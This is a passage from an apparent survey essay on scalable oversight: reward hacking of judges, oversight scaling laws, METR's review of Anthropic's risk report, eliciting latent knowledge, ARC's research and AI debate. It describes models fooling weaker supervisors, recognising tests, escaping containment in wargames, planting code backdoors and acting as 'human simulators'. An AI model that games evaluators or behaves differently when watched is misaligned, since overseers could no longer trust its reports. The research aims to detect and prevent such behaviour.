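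Hard questions make the problem worse. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards. If seven out of eight answers earn a reward, each of the seven is reinforced slightly. If only one does, it is reinforced seven times as strongly. On a question that the model can't solve, that one answer may well have earned its reward by fooling the supervisor.

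Better judges delay reward hacking but don't prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason before giving a verdict with small judges that don't, and used a much larger model to check the results. Every model trained against the small judges eventually earned very high rewards from them, but the larger model's scores for the same answers eventually fell. They fell to a very low level when the small judge didn't reason, whereas with a reasoning judge they rose more at first and then fell more slowly. Because the larger judge is also a model, the check would have missed any mistake it shared with the small judges.

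### A widening gap between supervisor and supervised

The supervisor may also be less capable than the model it checks, and one day it will have to be if the model is the most capable in existence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters. They had models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

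chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, but only one in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Skill at catching a deceiver may not rise at the same rate as general ability or skill at deceiving. The researchers therefore rated each model separately as an overseer and as a deceiver, and plotted both ratings against its general rating from Chatbot Arena. They then used lines fitted to these plots to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability.

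| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

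These figures already assume that developers close the gap in steps where that helps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes the checks are independent. If neighbouring models share a misconception, a mistake that passes one check is likely to pass the next, and the real odds would be worse.

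The games are simple, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, so I would not read the percentages as forecasts.

### When a model can still be a useful supervisor

Judging an answer is often easier than producing it, and in those cases a supervisor can be weaker than the model it checks. This works best when the answer comes with something to test, such as a working attack on a program. Judging is no longer easier when a model reports that a program has no holes. The backdoor game also offers some support for using weaker supervisors, since even the strongest opponents rarely beat the weakest overseers much more than half the time. This was because opponents had to write a program that passed its tests and also failed in a hidden way. More capable opponents won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no better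 hidden than those of weaker models.

Another reply is to use a supervisor that makes different mistakes from the answerer, but buying from another company doesn't guarantee that. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, though neither company had announced any connection. Voting may not help much either. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a varied panel may be more useful for finding disagreements that a person can settle by looking up the law. In training, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different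 mistakes.

Some developers may prefer a weaker supervisor because they trust it more. An older, smaller model is less likely to be capable of hiding a plan, and its mistakes should overlap less with those of a leading model. But it will reject some right answers that are too difficult for it to assess, and a model trained against it may quickly learn its weaknesses. A weaker supervisor is probably safest as a monitor whose verdicts are never used as a reward, on tasks where the capability gap is modest and misconduct leaves visible traces.

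### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These doubts bear on how companies argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes tests of the models' behaviour, as well as experience with earlier models, and the safeguards include automated monitoring. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

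METR had raised that concern before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it doubted that the company's tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. The tests had also missed some minor misconduct, which suggested that there might be more to find. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the wider field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good benchmark scores may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

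In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change.

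Jurkovic and colleagues still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than effective safeguards or alignment training, and that reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

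## The view that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Some researchers argue that even if a developer's evaluators had no faults and training rewarded only true answers, the model might still give dishonest answers later. A model can earn a perfect score either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what its evaluator will conclude, and both methods produce the same answers as long as the evaluator is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. Researchers often call the problem ELK.

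### A vault, a camera and a diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine an owner who keeps a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried them out. People rate the predicted videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

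Some of these action sequences stop the robber. Others let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or, in an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The predicted videos look alike and the actions are too intricate for anyone to follow, so the sequences all get the same rating.

But the predictor has to distinguish these cases. It can't reliably predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft unless it has somehow represented the photograph over the lens. If the owner could ask whether the video shows what is actually in the room, a "no" would be enough reason to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the trick worked.

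The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's network that answers questions in ordinary language. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so the developer trains the reporter on easy ones. In these, a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious, so people can label each case with confidence. The developer hopes the reporter will then answer correctly in the hard cases too, a result researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation.

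More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want the owner to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI. There may also be tricks that no sensor can detect. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes tiny hidden machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that would pass almost any experiment.

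### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, with probabilities that show how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

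The developer wants a direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables, checks whether it is inside the vault, and answers accordingly. But training might produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

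| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy robber takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and deceives the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only safe diamonds and clumsy robberies, so both reporters get every question right. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when the owner most needs the reporter. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistake. It need not have a hidden goal or any wish to deceive, because it was trained to predict people's labels.

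### Strategies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter, and the builder must either show that the situation is impossible or propose another method. The situation can be unlikely, but the failure must be clear. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have worked out enough to give a better one.

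The builder might start by improving the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

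The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that methods such as debate would make these assistants honest and useful. Even so, a network may learn to predict something with far fewer resources than anyone would need to learn to explain it. Their example is protein folding. A model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. With fixed resources, the predictor could have learned things that even well-assisted people have not, and a reporter that simulates those people would leave those things out.

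People could also try to adopt the predictor's own description of the world. They would then have to match the model's concepts to ours, a problem Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, someone has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault. That might be manageable, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about a messy network whose internal concepts have no recognisable human counterparts. Even if the right match exists, people may not know how to find it, and a search for any match that fits their labels could return the human simulator.

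Since better data didn't seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues considered penalties on the reporter's internal workings. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. The breaker replies that the dictionary grows with the predictor, so if the predictor is large and strange enough, simulating a person becomes simpler than translating. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues thought that choosing the training questions cleverly might fix this.

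Another penalty applies to reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a suspicious client who tests a Chinese translator by playing a recording in Japanese. If the translation is just as fluent, the translator is probably making it up. A human simulator would also work with many predictors, because it ignores almost everything in the predictor except the video. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers whenever it is attached to a different one.

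### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry had to withstand every counterexample found so far, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. An entry could therefore win without solving the problem. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The Center grouped about 90 percent of the entries into families and gave counterexamples for each family.

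**Reporters useful to another AI.** A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so its answers carry less information about what is really happening than an honest reporter's would. Several entrants proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. But a reporter can pass on information without being honest. For instance, it could use the choice between "the diamond is in the vault" and "the vault contains the diamond" as a code. Restricting the answers to a few fixed options and checking them for consistency would prevent this.

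The Alignment Research Center then pointed out that observations do not settle some questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reporter could give whatever answers to them best carried its code, and consistency checks would not detect this. The developer could leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but some unsettled questions are relevant. When tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts about the vault unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered with it.

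A developer could penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's activations have barely changed. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, and a direct translator reports a theft both times. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then abruptly says that the diamond is safe.

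This works only if similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, inserting "not" would barely change a sentence but would reverse its meaning. The direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty might fall more heavily on it. The Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

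Penalising a reporter for the number of activations it reads might favour honesty, because a direct translator can stop once it finds the diamond, while a human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a robber first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is fixed, the predictor's early calculations already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe can therefore stop earlier than an honest one, so the penalty can favour the dishonest reporter.

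The developer could decide in advance which activations the reporter may read. That fails if the predictor doesn't store each fact in a fixed place, because the permitted activations would then often lack information an honest reporter needs. A random selection doesn't help if simulating people takes much less information than translating, because almost any selection large enough for an honest reporter would also be large enough for a human simulator.

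### The theorems of 2026

These counterexamples are informal, and a cleverer strategy might have avoided them all. Friedl and colleagues therefore set out to prove a general limit. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, a model's decision and its reward. An arrow into the decision means the model has that information when it answers, and an arrow into the reward means the reward can depend on that fact.

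In one example, a model reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them. But nobody recorded the sunshine, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The developers can't reward the model for correct answers about sunshine, although the model may be able to infer it.

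Friedl and colleagues use separate diagrams for the world as it is and the world as the model believes it to be. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′:

P(Y = y, given what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′, given what the model observes)

Both probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. A model that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, is honest if it answers "sunny". The definition doesn't require it to mention its doubts.

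The theorems concern models that are "robustly capable", meaning they earn the highest possible expected reward under a range of conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the model learns of this, and its answers are checked against another weather station. A robustly capable model stops repeating the faulty reading and estimates the wind from its other information.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers are also true. The model must have enough information to settle the question, which rules out the referee whose linesmen are sometimes wrong. It must also be capable enough to use that information, which rules out a second referee who overrules linesmen who are always right because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. The proof relies on an earlier result that a model must have learned nearly the right probabilities if it does nearly as well as possible under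 every change of conditions. If the observations settle the question, the right answer has a true probability of 1, so the model's estimate eventually passes one half and the right answer becomes its best guess.

That is encouraging for a developer who can reward truth, but Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable model will be an evaluation simulator, the general name for a human simulator when the evaluator need not be a person. A mistake is learnable when the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and wrongly approves 50 that all contain the same subtle fault. A model that recognises the fault and reports it matches 950 labels, while a model that predicts the engineer's verdict matches all 1,000. If the engineer instead mislabels 50 programs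 unpredictably, the mistakes do less harm because the true answer is still the best prediction of each label.

Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training. The rewarded answers are therefore both true and what the engineer would say, so a model that uses its full capability gets a perfect score whether its goal is to report if the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. Later, the model has to judge code written to contain faults too subtle for the engineer to see, and models with these two goals give opposite answers.

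| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | The model's observations settle the answer, and the model is capable enough | Its honest answers are exactly the true ones |
| 5.1 | The evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training | Every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator |
| 5.2 | The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and training does not choose between robustly capable models | Training may produce an evaluation simulator |

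Several assumptions apply throughout. Each question asks for the value of one variable, and both sides understand what it means. The model is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The evaluator correctly understands how the world works and rewards answers that match its own best guess. The reward depends only on what the developers can observe. The model and the developers also divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the problem of matching concepts that Christiano and colleagues found difficult. Without that last assumption, honesty would probably be harder to obtain, and perhaps even to define.

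Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also depend on some technical assumptions. They hold for almost all situations with one decision and one reward, provided that a change in conditions can change the best way to answer and that the answer affects only the reward. The last assumption rules out persuasion, so the theorems don't strictly apply to Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the model's argument influenced the evaluator's verdict.

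Theorem 5.2 is narrower than the word "impossibility" in the paper's title may suggest. It rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and only for training that doesn't choose between equally capable models. It doesn't give the probability that such training will produce an evaluation simulator, and it would hold even if this almost never happened. The result also follows almost directly from its premise, since a method with no preference between two models can return either. The theorem is mainly useful for showing what a solution would need.

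One possibility is to use the model's internals, for example by rewarding it based on its activations as well as its answers. Another is that training naturally favours honest models, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. But Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all its developers know, it could return either model. An undiscovered bias towards honesty might make every model honest in practice, but nobody would have a guarantee until someone showed that the bias existed.

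### Whether the worst case is the usual case

A critic can accept all of this and still expect ordinary training to work. The Alignment Research Center said that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer. One reason to expect this is that the predictor has already found the diamond.

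The counterexamples also depend on assumptions that are hard to satisfy together. The predictor has to be so large that it is hard to translate, yet have a short enough description that a bad reporter can easily recognise it. Simulating a person has to be easy by comparison. A real model might not meet all these conditions, in which case a simple penalty on complexity or computing time could be enough.

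Many machine learning researchers are also optimistic because a small model may learn to be honest while translation is simple, and later updates may then preserve that honesty more easily than they replace it. The Alignment Research Center considered a version in which developers train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of modelling the world alongside the old one. The reporter must then learn to translate the new part all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier. This could happen, but it is far from obvious that it would be typical.

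Christiano and colleagues give two practical reasons for focusing on the worst case. A method that works because people can still catch a model's mistakes may fail quickly once they can't, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Researchers can also test many more strategies on paper than in experiments. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

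This reply is stronger against Theorem 5.2 than against Theorem 5.1. An evaluator that never errs in training is an idealisation. Real evaluators make predictable mistakes, as Wen and colleagues found when people checked programs with a few simple tests. Where such mistakes occur, training favours a model that copies them, so a developer can't assume that training is neutral between honesty and simulation. But real models are not perfectly capable, and one may never learn its evaluator's rarer mistakes. Theorems of this kind can't establish how often honesty survives in practice, so experiments are needed to find out.

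### What the Center has pursued since

The Alignment Research Center has since moved from judging answers towards explaining how networks produce them. In late 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera. The developer would then check whether the same reason accounts for the prediction in a new case. If the diamond appears because someone has put a photograph over the lens, the normal reason no longer applies, and the developer gets a warning without having to understand the trick.

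It may not always be possible to tell one reason from another, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a number a and checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Primes pass for every a that they don't divide. But a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Passing the test corresponds to a camera showing smiling people, being prime to the people really being happy, and being a Carmichael number to someone having tampered with the camera. If a predictor's internal calculations likewise didn't distinguish happiness from tampering, examining those calculations might not help.

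By 2026 this idea was "mostly on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda. Nobody had managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The Center was working instead on estimating a network's behaviour directly from its weights, without relying on samples of its answers. Sampling can easily miss a model that behaves well a million times and then does something disastrous. The Center aims to estimate the probability of disaster even if no sample contains one, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

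The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that for any network design there is a way to do this at least as well as sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. The Center has a method that beats sampling for a simple type of network. Trained networks are harder because training fills them with structure that random ones lack, and the researchers did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure. They had also spent little time on real-world data. Cryptography suggests another obstacle, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The Center proposes to watch the network throughout training and record the structure as it forms.

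Another question is what an explanation should include. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that a model's secret plans may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so an explanation of why it performs well could leave them out. Any method would have to capture such plans without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance. A researcher at the Center later replied that the Center had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

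Christiano has since returned to lead the Center. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as a bet that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first claim is very likely true but the second is probably false. If the plan succeeds, developers could predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano puts the chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

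## The view that argument between models can expose falsehoods

Advocates of debate accept that people can't judge a very capable model's answers directly. They instead want models to break a hard question down until a person can check what remains. In mathematics, people can sometimes go further and do without trusting the model at all.

### A proof that a program can check

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. It states that wherever this function equals zero, except at the negative even numbers, the input has a real part of one half. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully. Yet the people who develop and use the Lean language certified it as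 correct a day after its release, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Proofs in Lean are formal, which means that software can check every step against the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). A small program called the kernel does the checking, and it rejects an invalid step whether the author was careless or dishonest. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel and that a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody slipped in an unproved assumption. Sutherland also compared the proof's copy of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with the official one and found the files identical (*Verification files for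 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The checking program could itself have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that the number of bugs found in proof checkers spiked in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Two checkers of this kind accepted Alpöge's proof.

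None of these programs can check whether the theorem in the file is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A short Lean version that looks right states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

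According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person has about twenty lines to read for the Riemann hypothesis. Even these took some care to get right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that the first version they announced did not exclude the input 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. It is about −0.977, so the mistake would have done no harm, but the current version excludes 1 anyway.

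Other theorems need much more reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A reader can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. OpenAI recently released 290 theorems with Lean code. It never claimed that the code always covered the paper's main theorem, and for about 38 of them the code neither states nor proves it.

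People can therefore be sure that a theorem is true long before they understand why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the Riemann proof still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. An owner who wants to know whether a program is safe would need a similar proof, but would first have to define in Lean everything that counts as an attack. For most questions, nobody can write such a definition.

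### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two models. Each model answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, and both learn by playing many such games. The models may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, people can use the answers without running the debate.

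In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can check both. The debaters don't go through every argument for every destination, because a debater who switches from one line of argument to another loses.

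The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues leave this for experiments to settle, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations.

This judge can settle the questions in a class called NP with the help of one adviser, however untrustworthy. A "yes" answer to any of these questions has a short proof that is quick to check. Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Finding one could take too long, but if the adviser names a divisor, the judge can check it with one division.

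A "no" often has no short proof, as with a report that a program has no security holes. A second adviser helps because it is rewarded for finding a hole that the first one denied. Longer debates can settle questions with more layers, such as whether Alice can win a game however Bob replies to each of her moves. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE by hearing two debaters who play perfectly. This class contains all the questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time.

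Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is an example. No judge could examine every possible game to find out who wins from a given position. But if two perfect players play on from there, the judge can watch that one game and count the score.

### A debate that ends in one step

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can narrow. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then divide the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which.

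| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one, without having to count the primes. A dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about thirty rounds. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts in every round, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

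Irving and colleagues also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one chosen in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it favored the right digit in 88.9 percent of cases. The result shows that having opponents choose the evidence can help a weak judge, but every pixel was accurate, which can't be assumed of statements in ordinary language.

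Human judges are also more likely to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, and a debater could exploit this. Debate gives little protection against a misconception that both models share, since neither is likely to dispute it.

### Errors that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which of Alice's counts were wrong. With large numbers, finding the wrong ones could require more calculation than he can do. The original theory avoided the problem by assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power.

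Without that assumption, Alice can use an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims the number is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he disputes one at random, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

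Obfuscated arguments also arose in practice, without anyone planning them. They appeared in 2020, when Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano held debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions (described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But this gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was that the debaters could go straight to the disputed point. For a large program, Alice would have to write documentation answering every plausible objection in advance.

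Prover-estimator debate also narrows the dispute, but it gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that part. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses when she is wrong, and the amount depends on the size of the error.

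Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each contains no factor, when exactly one does. Neither she nor Bob knows which one, so Bob gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 75 percent is too low, she gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Her only other reward depends on whether her original answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, and Bob is confident that the number is not prime.

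Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's score low, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can earn a good score against any estimator, however powerful. Rewards increase from round to round, so even if the estimator gives false probabilities at first, the honest prover can more than make up its losses once the estimator or the human judge gives a true one.

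Under these guarantees, Bob's effort is a fixed multiple of Alice's only if each claim has few parts, because the bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct.

The second guarantee needs two further assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with a hundred necessary steps is unstable, because a 1 percent doubt about each step is consistent with certainty that one of them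 is wrong. The protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

For the owner's program, Alice would have to supply enough tests that no single one was decisive. That seems a reasonable demand, although some true answers may have no stable argument that a model can find. The theory is also still developing. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers later corrected.

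### When debate helps a weaker model judge

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer to a judge. As in ordinary RLHF, nobody points out the flaws in a persuasive answer.

Akbir Khan and colleagues published the best-known early experiments in 2024. The debaters were stronger models that could read a passage hidden from the weaker judges, and debate made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that same year that debate had less effect, or none, when judges had the same information as the debaters. Some of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

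Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder case. A strong model answered a question, and a second copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model read the question, the answer and both copies' arguments, then judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

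The researchers also looked at some transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had checked the answer itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
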